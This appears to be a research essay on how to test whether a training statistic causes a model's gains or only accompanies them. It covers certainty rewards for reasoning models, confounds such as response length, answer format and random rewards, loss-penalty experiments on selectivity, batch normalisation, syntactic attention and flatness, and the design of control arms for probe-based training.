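A certainty reward does contain information, since models are often more certain when they are right. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model is from giving every possible next token the same probability. As Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, define it, the self-certainty of a response of $T$ tokens is

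$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\log p_t(v),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $U$ gives each token probability $1/|V|$. (The paper prints the expanded form with both signs reversed, which would make the number fall as certainty rises.)

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including those the model almost never uses. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. The self-certainty is 1.29 and the entropy is 0.77. If the probabilities change to 0.6, 0.398, 0.001 and 0.001, self-certainty nearly doubles to 2.43, while entropy falls only to 0.69. The probabilities of the two leading tokens barely change. Training can therefore raise self-certainty sharply by making unlikely tokens even less likely, with little effect on what the model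 writes.

The proposed mechanism is sharpening, which strengthens preferences the model already had. If the responses a model is certain of are more often right, then rewarding certainty makes right responses more probable. Among early reports, Wu and colleagues describe large gains from certainty rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes as large as those from training with correct answers. Chen and colleagues cite similar claims from Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who minimised entropy directly. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21.4 points from random rewards, so its gains from certainty rewards are hard to attribute to certainty without a random-reward run for comparison.

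Jin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Intuitor, tested four certainty rewards by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. The rewards were based on self-certainty, token entropy, the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, and the gap in probability between its two leading tokens. For comparison, they also trained the same model with GRPO, rewarding it when its programs passed test cases. The last two columns show the results at step 100.

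| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards | Test-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy over the response | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The model trained on the token-entropy reward reached its best accuracy, 16.6%, at step 30 on a benchmark of 279 programming problems. The model trained on the test-case reward reached 15.4% at step 100. The difference is about three problems, and the higher figure is the peak of a fluctuating curve, so it isn't evidence that rewarding certainty worked better. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four certainty rewards, and the model trained on self-certainty was down to 9.3% by step 200.

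The test-case reward improved accuracy but hardly changed self-certainty. The certainty rewards raised self-certainty by 29% to 52% without any lasting improvement in accuracy. Self-certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which made it less useful for distinguishing them, so the second premise failed here, as it had in the Countdown study.

Jin and colleagues also tried certainty training as a warm-up for training on test cases. Forty steps of test-case training, starting from the self-certainty model at step 50, brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from scratch. Starting from step 105 gave 12.0%. With the token-entropy reward, the same procedure gave 15.1% and 14.8%, so the damage wasn't always lasting. Early certainty training gave later training no advantage with either reward.

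### What else could move both

Shorter responses may explain the improvement in the programming study. Jin and colleagues cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and early responses averaged about 7,300, so many were probably cut off before they finished a program. Any training that shortened responses would let more of them finish. Short responses also scored higher on certainty, whatever the difficulty of the problem, so certainty and accuracy could have risen together at first because responses got shorter. The study didn't test this directly, but one result is consistent with it. When the limit at evaluation was about 16,000 tokens, the two best certainty-trained models solved 14.0% and 14.7% of problems at step 80, compared with 17.9% for the model trained on test cases.

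Reasoning length can also change how a certainty score relates to correctness. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, studied rewards based on the probability a model gives to the known correct answer after its reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, these probabilities became more alike and separated right responses from wrong ones less well. Self-certainty doesn't use the correct answer, so the result may not apply to it exactly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model whose written reasoning can be switched on and off. A higher probability for the final answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on, even though the weights were the same. Training that changes how much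 a model reasons might therefore reverse the correlation that justified the reward.

Training can raise a model's score just by changing how it formats its answers. Many evaluation programs look for the final answer inside a marked box. On one science question, a base model wrote that the correct answer was B, and its trained successor put B in a box. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same responses to 500 such questions in two ways. The gain from training was 30.6 points when the program read only the box, but 9.8 points when it also read answers stated in the text.

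Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. When language models, rather than the second program, read the responses, the share was 77%. The training had rewarded correct mathematics, not certainty, but certainty could easily rise too, because a model that always ends its answers the same way has little uncertainty about how to end them. However, format made almost no difference on free-form mathematics, where both models in each pair already used the box, or in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method.

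The prompt can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu complain more broadly that papers on reinforcement learning often report lower accuracy for the starting model than official or standardised evaluations do. A low starting figure makes the gain from any reward, even a random one, look larger.

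Fluency is harder to separate from certainty, because a model gives high probabilities to phrasing it has seen often. A familiar method for a familiar problem is both easier to predict and more likely to be right. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether certainty measures anything beyond fluency. They sampled ten responses to each question and kept the one with the highest certainty. Then they recomputed the scores while blocking the model's access to earlier reasoning steps, so that each step was scored on its own. They also shuffled the steps and used a much smaller model to compute the scores.

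In most cases, the chosen responses were about as accurate as before. A score that barely depends on whether one step follows from another can't be measuring the validity of the argument, though it can still be higher for fluent arguments that happen to be right. Accuracy dropped more in some cases, particularly on hard science questions, but the paper's text and tables give different sizes for these drops. The test is also uninformative when the responses are about equally accurate. One model scored above 95% on MATH-500 with either version of the scores, which suggests that most of its responses were already right. The study tested choosing among finished responses, so it doesn't establish how much fluency contributes when certainty is a training reward.

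Entropy is a confound when S is another statistic, such as a probe's score. Training on the probe may sharpen all of the model's choices, whatever the probe detects, and this raises accuracy if the model's most likely answers are mostly right. Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens the choices, without any training. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31. A researcher could therefore lower the original model's temperature until its entropy matches the trained model's. If accuracy matches too, sharpening is enough to explain the gain, and what the probe detects is irrelevant. When S is certainty itself, the same result would support the causal claim, because temperature changes certainty while the weights stay fixed.

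Many steps of optimisation can shift a model even if the reward doesn't favour any answer. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave random rewards to models under several algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, but GRPO and the related PPO could move it considerably in either direction. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO also drifted toward options that were more likely at the start, but the basic policy gradient didn't. This drift makes a model more certain, and also more accurate if the likelier options are right. Reporting the best of many checkpoints adds to the problem, because some will score higher than others by chance.

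### The defence, and a fair comparison

A defender of certainty rewards can accept nearly all of this. The practical claim is that these rewards improve a model when nobody has an answer key, and that claim doesn't depend on whether the model learns something new or uses what it already knows more reliably. Collapse after a hundred steps is a reason to stop training earlier. Jin and colleagues themselves suggest limiting such rewards to the early stages of training, with a moderate number of responses per problem and a high sampling temperature.

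Greater certainty could have caused the improvement even if we can explain where the extra right answers came from. If Qwen had memorised an answer but gave it only half the time, making it more certain would make it give that answer more often. A defender of this view can cite the random-reward results, because clipped training on random rewards also makes the model more certain.

The runs without clipping are the main difficulty for that last argument, because accuracy improved in them while certainty fell. Certainty may still have mattered in some runs and something else in others. The practical defence is stronger, but it supports only a claim about the whole training procedure. A company could reasonably use a certainty reward that reliably raised accuracy by five points without knowing whether shorter answers, better formatting or certainty itself caused the gain.

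In their general-audience summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend that future studies include spurious rewards as diagnostic controls. For a certainty reward, a particularly close comparison would train one model on the usual scores and another on scores shuffled among the responses to each problem. Both models would train for the same length of time, with the same algorithm and the same set of reward values, but only one would receive rewards that matched its responses. The researcher would test both on problems written after the original model's release, read their answers with the same program, and repeat each run several times.

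If both models improved equally, the gain would not depend on what the score measures. In Shao and colleagues' results, the equivalent comparison attributes only 7.7 points (29.1 − 21.4) to the information in a perfectly accurate reward. If the model with matched rewards did better, the score's information about the responses would have contributed. But that information could be about length or fluency, and the result wouldn't show that the model improved because its certainty rose. The researcher would also need to compare the two models at equal response lengths, although shortening responses may be one way that certainty has its effect.

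## What have experiments that pushed a statistic up or down during training shown?

Rewarding a statistic usually produces one trained model, with the statistic pushed in one direction. An older method, used mostly on image classifiers and small language models, is to train many copies of a network, vary how strongly training pushes the statistic, including not at all, and compare the copies' behaviour.

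### Adding a term to the loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network's predictions are poor. To push on S, the researcher adds it to the loss with a weight λ:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,S(\theta).$$

A positive λ penalises S, a negative λ rewards it, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. She trains networks at several values of λ, each from several random starting points (seeds), and looks at how Y varies.

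The gradient here passes through the measurement, unlike in the Countdown study, so training can change the activations used to compute S even if the network's outputs stay the same. Training also keeps the task loss, so the network still has to learn its task.

We should expect some loss of performance whatever S measures. Suppose a network has one weight $w$, the task loss is $(w-3)^2$ and $S = w$. The total loss, $(w-3)^2 + \lambda w$, is smallest at $w = 3 - \lambda/2$, where the task loss is $\lambda^2/4$. Setting λ to 2 or −2 therefore raises the task loss from 0 to 1. Any pressure that moves a network away from its best weights raises the task loss on the training data, so a fall in performance at extreme values of λ is weak evidence about S. Measuring how far S can move before performance falls is more informative, as is finding that performance on new data improves.

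Penalising a statistic S during training is better at showing that a network can produce behaviour Y without S than at showing that it needs S to do so. If the penalty drives S to nearly zero and Y persists, the trained network is an example of Y without S, whatever else the penalty did. A network trained without the penalty may still use S, because the penalised one may have learned a substitute. If Y falls along with S, the penalty may have reduced Y by damaging something else, particularly when training can lower S in several ways.

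### Neurons that respond to one class

Some units in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. Researchers often cite such units to explain what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need them. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

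where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.6 on dogs and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. S was the average over the whole network except the output layer.

Earlier studies had deleted selective units from trained networks and obtained conflicting results. Deletion shows how well a trained network performs without a unit, but other units may duplicate its function. Deletion can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

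Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each value of λ. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, ordinary training gave a selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6% on a benchmark of small photographs. A moderate penalty cut selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A penalty that cut selectivity to 0.12 gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training, and stronger penalties reduced it. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength they tried, and stronger rewards lowered it to about 25%. In a second network on an easier benchmark, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

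A penalty on the selectivity of single units might just spread that selectivity across combinations of units, where the measure would not detect it. To check, the researchers searched for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had mostly removed selectivity rather than spread it across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

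For these networks, most class selectivity was a by-product, and in ResNet18 the natural amount was slightly harmful. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), a later study that Leavitt and Morcos also worked on, complicates this. In ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the data and fell over the next few. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

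Selectivity therefore seems to help that network early in training and to be mostly unnecessary later, although the early penalty may have disrupted something else. The two studies got different results for penalties applied from the start. They used different networks and datasets, and either difference could be the reason. Ranadive and colleagues say they don't know how early selectivity helps.

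### Batch normalisation and shifting inputs

Batch normalisation standardises a network's activations as it trains. For each unit, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation,

$$\hat x = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B},$$

and then applies a learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added it to a leading image classifier and matched the original's performance in 7% of the training steps. They had designed it to reduce *internal covariate shift*, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training alters the layers before it. In this case S is the covariate shift and Y is how well the network trains.

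Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, kept batch normalisation in place but undid its supposed effect of stabilising the inputs to later layers. They trained an image classifier without batch normalisation, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalising layer. The noise's distribution changed at every training step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without.

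The noise changed S more directly than a penalty in the loss would, and it kept the treatment fixed, so this is a better test of whether batch normalisation works by reducing covariate shift. The same noise stopped the network without normalisation from training, so unstable inputs can do harm. Batch normalisation may protect a network from this harm, because each normalising layer re-centres its inputs. But if batch normalisation keeps its advantage when the inputs are made unstable, more stable inputs can't be the main reason for that advantage.

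Santurkar and colleagues also tested a definition of covariate shift closer to the original concern about training. They measured how much the gradient for one layer changes after the earlier layers are updated. On this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it but still trained better, even though batch normalisation was supposed to help by reducing shift.

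Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so a gradient stays accurate over a longer step. They proved that it improves smoothness under certain conditions, and found that other normalisation methods gave similar smoothness and performance. But none of these experiments varied smoothness alone, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against the covariate shift explanation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against covariate shift and suggests that part of the benefit comes from adjusting the length and direction of a weight vector separately during training. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another proposal, that batch normalisation makes networks with skip connections rely on their shallower paths early in training.

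### Attention that follows grammar

BERT is a language model that learns by predicting words hidden from a text. During training, some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that this pattern appears abruptly and that the model's performance on a grammar test improves abruptly soon afterwards.

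The order of events suggests that the attention pattern helps the model to learn grammar. But across training runs with different seeds, the two were uncorrelated. To test the link, they changed the loss to

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j),$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. They trained models with the pattern suppressed throughout, with it promoted throughout, and with it suppressed only for a while at the start. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model rates the grammatical sentence higher, and the language-task score is the average after fine-tuning on a standard set of tasks.

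| Attention pattern | Loss on hidden words | Language tasks | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. Guessing would score 0.50, and the ordinary model scored 0.24 above that while the suppressed model scored 0.17 above it. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost.

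The fall to 0.67 is good evidence that suppression hurts, but besides preventing heads from specialising, the penalty discourages any attention to grammatically related words, which help predict a hidden word for many reasons. The suppressed model also got worse at the hidden-word task and at the other language tasks. Training another group of models with an equal penalty on attention to nearby but grammatically unrelated words would help show how much of the loss is specific to syntax.

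Promoting the pattern left the grammar score unchanged and made the model much worse in other respects. From the suppression result alone, a reader might have concluded that more of the pattern would be better. Together, the results suggest that syntactic attention contributes to grammar up to roughly the level it reaches naturally, and that forcing more of it is harmful.

Briefly suppressing the pattern seemed to improve the loss, and it made the pattern appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty stopped. The improvement is the least secure finding because the loss fell by only 0.02, the researchers picked 3,000 steps as the best of several stopping points, and the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Stopping the penalty while the model was in the middle of another abrupt change gave the worst results.

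The study is now a standard example of learning about models by intervening while they train. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares an author with the study, cites it as showing that internal syntactic structure "precipitates" the learning of grammatical rules. The timing and the suppression result support that reading, unless it means that the rules can only be learned this way.

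### Flat and sharp solutions

A network's solution is *sharp* if small changes to its weights raise the training loss a lot, and *flat* if they don't. Flat solutions often do better on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) used this observation to develop SAM, a training method that lowers the loss and its sharpness together. SAM improved accuracy on new data, and the obvious explanation is that flatness causes the improvement.

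In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this explanation on a problem small enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer networks on 100 examples, proved what the flattest solutions look like, and checked which ones SAM finds.

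| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions work on new data? | Does the one SAM finds? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

(The proof for simplified batch normalisation needs an extra assumption about the training set.)

A bias term, a constant added to a unit's input, can keep the unit inactive on every input except one training example. A network can therefore memorise the training set with one unit per example and output zero for every other input, which counts as a wrong answer. Another network, with four active units, can compute the product correctly for every possible input.

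Wen and colleagues showed that both networks are as flat as a solution can be. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvature over all the weights. When a network fits its training data exactly under squared error, this is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 L = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the output for example $i$. With bias terms, each squared norm is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $d = 30$, the smallest possible sharpness is $4\sqrt{31}$, or about 22.3, and both the memorising network and the correct one reach it. The same value of S can go with perfect performance on new data or with complete failure, so lowering S can't be enough to ensure Y.

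In the experiment with bias terms, SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary training with weight decay did, but that solution performed much worse on new data. With layer normalisation, some solutions of minimal sharpness also just memorise the training data, but SAM found one that performed well on new data. Something about SAM other than minimising sharpness must have led it to that solution, and Wen and colleagues don't claim to know what.

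These networks are tiny, and the proofs concern whether flatness is sufficient, so it could still be necessary. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that a different measure, relative flatness, may be necessary. They calculated it at one layer, in a way that isn't affected by rescaling the weights, because rescaling does change ordinary sharpness, which can be high in networks that perform well. When they penalised relative flatness, image classifiers, language models and networks trained on toy arithmetic all took much longer to start doing well on new data.

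A delay is weaker evidence than a failure, and pushing a network towards sharp solutions could slow learning for other reasons. But Han and colleagues also tried encouraging and preventing neural collapse, the tendency of a network's representations to form one tight cluster for each class, and neither changed performance on new data. So pressure on a network's internal geometry doesn't always slow learning, which makes the result for flatness more convincing.

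### What the informative designs had in common

The clearest of these results are negative, partly because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. A network that trains quickly despite unstable inputs refutes the claim that batch normalisation needs stable inputs, and a flat network that fails on new data refutes the claim that flatness guarantees success. Supporting a positive claim requires ruling out the other effects of the same training, which none of these experiments does completely.

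Moving S in both directions was also worth the extra work. Raising class selectivity and syntactic attention, as well as lowering them, greatly changed researchers' conclusions about both. Varying when the pressure was applied was useful too, since Ranadive and colleagues would have found no role for selectivity if they had looked only after training. A second measure of the property can catch a penalty that lowered S without changing the property itself, as Leavitt and Morcos feared.

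*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies several of these methods to current language models. Deng claims that training a model to stop favouring wrong answers in its middle layers makes its right answers more robust.

### Right answers from wrong middles

Deng wrote 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in something that reverses the answer, usually a fact or a negation. "The permit is valid" and "The permit is not valid" would be such a pair, with "yes" and "no" as the candidate answers. For each text, the logit lens gives a margin at each layer ℓ, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Subtracting one text's margin from its partner's gives

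$$D(\ell) = \text{margin}_a(\ell) - \text{margin}_b(\ell).$$

The subtraction removes any general preference for "yes", because that preference appears in both margins. The sign of $D$ at the last layer gives the model's final decision. The *dip* is the furthest $D$ goes in the opposite direction between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. If $D$ is −0.6 at its lowest in the middle layers and +5 at the end, the dip is 0.6.

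The lens may misread middle layers, so Deng also transplanted the activation from a middle layer into a neutral text and recorded which answer the model then favoured. In Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 when measured with the lens but 0.023 with the transplant.

If late layers correct a wrong preference, weakening them should bring the wrong answer back. Deng turned off the contributions of the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a task about who did what to whom, the answer changed for 29.3% of items in the third with the largest dips, compared with 3.4% in the third with the smallest. This is direct evidence that the model relies on its late layers more for some items than for others, but less direct evidence about the dip, since high-dip items may be harder in other ways.

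To reduce the dip, Deng fine-tuned models with a hinge penalty, which charges for a wrong preference and ignores a right one. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\,-m_\ell\big),$$

where $m_\ell$ is the lens margin in favour of the right answer and the sum covers layers between 30% and 85% of depth. A margin of −0.6 adds 0.6 to the sum, and a margin of +0.3 adds nothing. Deng compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for the same time, and with fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers.

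Y was accuracy after compression, which simplifies a model's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that has fewer independent directions, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 240 new items. For the fine-tuned models, the accuracies after compression are averages over three seeds.

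| Measure | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip, by transplant | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy, no compression | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Accuracy, middle layers compressed | 0.696 | 0.872 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy, late layers compressed | 0.938 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy, 3-bit quantisation | 0.463 | 0.493 | 0.528 |

The penalty applied only to the lens measurement, but the dip also fell by 70% on the transplant measurement. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell by 67%. This strongly supports the first two premises, that S moved and that it still measures what it did before. The Countdown study had no comparable evidence.

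### Did the smaller dip cause the robustness?

Deng's data can't show that the dip affects ordinary accuracy. Both kinds of fine-tuning brought accuracy close to 100%, leaving no room for improvement, and the model with a much larger dip made no more mistakes. Any claim about the dip's effect has to be limited to compression, and in practice to compression of the middle layers, because both fine-tuned models were nearly perfect after late-layer compression and the difference between them after quantisation was not significant in any seed.

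The effect appeared in an unexpected place. If late layers rescue the answer from a wrong preference, a smaller dip should matter most when the late layers are damaged. In Deng's tests on smaller models before fine-tuning, the dip predicted which items would fail after late-layer compression but not which would fail after middle-layer compression. Some later tests, which used another task and damaged the middle layers in another way, did find a link. Deng describes the audit and the repair as addressing different kinds of damage. That may be right, but then the evidence for late rescue doesn't directly explain why the penalty helps.

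The gain of 7 points is also uncertain, because it comes from only three pairs of runs. In those pairs, the items that only the penalised model got right outnumbered those that only the ordinary model got right by 36 to 6, 14 to 3 and 17 to 7. With 240 items, those are gains of 12.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. Deng tested each pair separately and found two of the three differences significant, but these tests only show that those particular models differ. Testing whether the penalty itself helps requires treating each pair of runs as a single observation, which gives a mean gain of 7.1 points with a 95% interval from about −5 to +19. The penalty probably does help, since all three pairs agree on the direction, but a few more seeds would do a lot to confirm it.

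Ordinary fine-tuning provides stronger evidence against the causal reading. It raised the dip from 0.230 to 0.378, but it also raised accuracy after middle-layer compression from 0.696 to 0.872. If the dip were the main influence on robustness, robustness should have fallen. Something else about fine-tuning added 17.6 points, more than twice what the penalty added on top of fine-tuning. The smaller model shows the same pattern. A larger dip may still do some harm that the other benefits of fine-tuning outweigh, but the dip is not the only influence on robustness, and probably not the largest.

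Deng also reports a dose-response relationship in which runs with smaller dips at the end of training had higher accuracy after compression. The figures come from single runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Final dip, by lens | Accuracy after middle-layer compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.887 |
| Last quarter of layers only | 0.56 | 0.850 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.900 |
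| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.975 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.975 |

Deng calls the relationship monotonic, but accuracy falls between the first two rows even though the dip gets smaller. The gains are also out of proportion to the reductions in the dip. Moving from ordinary training to the weakest penalty cut the dip by 0.46 and added 1.3 points, while moving from there to λ = 0.2 cut it by only 0.12 more and added 7.5. A threshold could produce this pattern, and so could an effect of the penalty that doesn't depend on the dip. A dose-response in λ shows that a stronger penalty gives more robustness, which isn't quite the same as showing that a smaller dip does.

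At 7 billion parameters, the model with only its last quarter of layers trained scored 0.963, against 0.925 for the penalised model and 0.788 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training the last quarter leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it can't have removed a wrong preference that forms there, yet it still made the model robust to middle-layer damage. Deng lists this as a single exception, and it may be noise. The accuracies in this part of the study all match multiples of one eightieth after rounding, so the test probably had 80 items, and the lead over the penalised model would be three items. The lead over ordinary fine-tuning would be 14 items, which is harder to dismiss. A model can apparently become robust in a way that doesn't involve the dip.

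One possible explanation for the gain in robustness is a wider final margin, the gap between the two answers at the output. Compression disturbs the logits, and a wider margin means it takes a larger disturbance to change the answer. Deng found that a small final margin predicts which items fail after quantisation better than the dip does. The penalty pushes the middle layers towards the right answer, and because layers add to a shared stream, this could widen the final margin too. Training only the last layers could widen it directly. If penalised and ordinary models were equally robust on items with the same final margin, the wider margin would account for the gain, but it would still be unclear whether removing the dip had widened it.

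## Which comparisons between trained models separate a cause from a by-product?

Deng compared the dip penalty with ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment couldn't show whether an unrelated penalty on the middle layers would have helped as much. Testing that would require another *arm*, a group of models whose training differs from the rest in one chosen feature.

### Designing the arms

Suppose a linear probe at layer 20 of a 28-layer model reads the last token of a problem and predicts whether the model will solve it. S is the probe's raw score, and Y is the share of new problems that a checking program marks as solved. The probe runs before the model writes anything, so the answer can't affect S.

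She trains the baseline arm on the ordinary task loss and changes one thing in each of the others.

| Arm | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| S up, and S down | Any extra term in the loss changes Y | Side effects that reverse when S does |
| Random or shuffled-label probe | Pressure on any activations changes Y | Something else that the real probe detects |
| Task training with S held fixed | Y improves without any change in S | A second encoding of the same property |
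| S up through different layers | Changing particular weights affects Y by a side route | Side effects common to every route |

The training arms being compared have to match in everything except the factor being tested. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), the control arms share the main arm's prompts, vocabulary, data order, optimiser and number of updates, and differ only in which of two words is the label for each prompt.

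Moving S in both directions separates effects that depend on the direction from those that don't. Suppose any extra loss term adds 3 points to accuracy, and moving S up by 2 adds another 4 while moving it down by 2 subtracts 4. Accuracy rises by 7 in the up arm and falls by 1 in the down arm. The average of the two changes, 3, is the effect of having an extra term. Half the difference between them, 4, is the effect that reverses with the direction. But side effects through shared weights reverse too. In the three-weight network described earlier, a step of −0.1 on S lowers S by 0.2 and y by 0.1, although y doesn't depend on S.

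*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on text that amplified, attenuated or reversed a grammatical pattern, with five runs in each arm. Its measure of the model's preference shifted by +0.73, −0.43 and −0.29 respectively, but by only +0.03 in a control arm, so fine-tuning by itself can't explain the shifts.

The simplest choice for the random-probe arm is a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew directions from a normal distribution and found that they distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations at close to chance. But random directions can do better than chance. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that they predicted correct answers with an AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74, whereas probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed between 0.48 and 0.51. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes making a shuffled-label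 probe by permuting the labels of the training examples and leaving the activations unchanged. This keeps the number of examples in each class but breaks the connection between label and activation.

These studies used the controls to judge how well a probe reads a property. The researcher would instead train on the control probe's score, just as she does on the real probe's. She should scale the control score to vary as much as the real one across ordinary prompts, because otherwise the same λ would push harder in one arm. She should also fit the control probe with the same penalty on large weights, because without it least squares would turn chance covariances with the shuffled labels into large weights on directions that hardly vary.

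A single control probe may be unrepresentative. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that shuffled-label and random-direction controls differed more in spread than in average, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten permutations across three model seeds. In a training experiment, each run in the control arm should use a newly drawn probe. If Y rises as much in this arm as in the S-up arm, the gain doesn't depend on what the real probe detects, just as gains from random rewards don't depend on the answers.

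To hold S fixed while training on the task, she adds a penalty for any departure from the starting model's score $S_0(x)$ on each prompt $x$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mu\,E_x\big[(S_\theta(x) - S_0(x))^2\big].$$

The penalty applies to each prompt separately because an average can stay constant while the individual scores change. If accuracy improves as much with the penalty as in the baseline arm, a change in S wasn't necessary for the improvement. If it improves less, the constraint may simply have made learning harder, so another arm should hold a random probe's score fixed in the same way. The comparison is informative only if S changes during ordinary training, because otherwise there is no change for the penalty to prevent.

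For the last row of the table, she raises S by training only layers 1–10 in one arm and only layers 11–20 in the other, with the later layers frozen in both. She stops each run when S reaches the same level. If Y depends only on S, it should be the same in both arms, even though different weights changed.

### An experiment with four arms

He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, carried out part of this design on Llama-2-7B. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave the model the same question twice, once after correctly labelled examples and once after examples with shuffled labels. S was the average distance between the attention weights in the two cases,

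$$S = E\,\lVert a - a'\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2}.$$

It reaches its maximum, about 1.414, when each attention head puts all its weight on a single token, which differs in each case. Y was accuracy after the correct examples minus accuracy after the shuffled ones.

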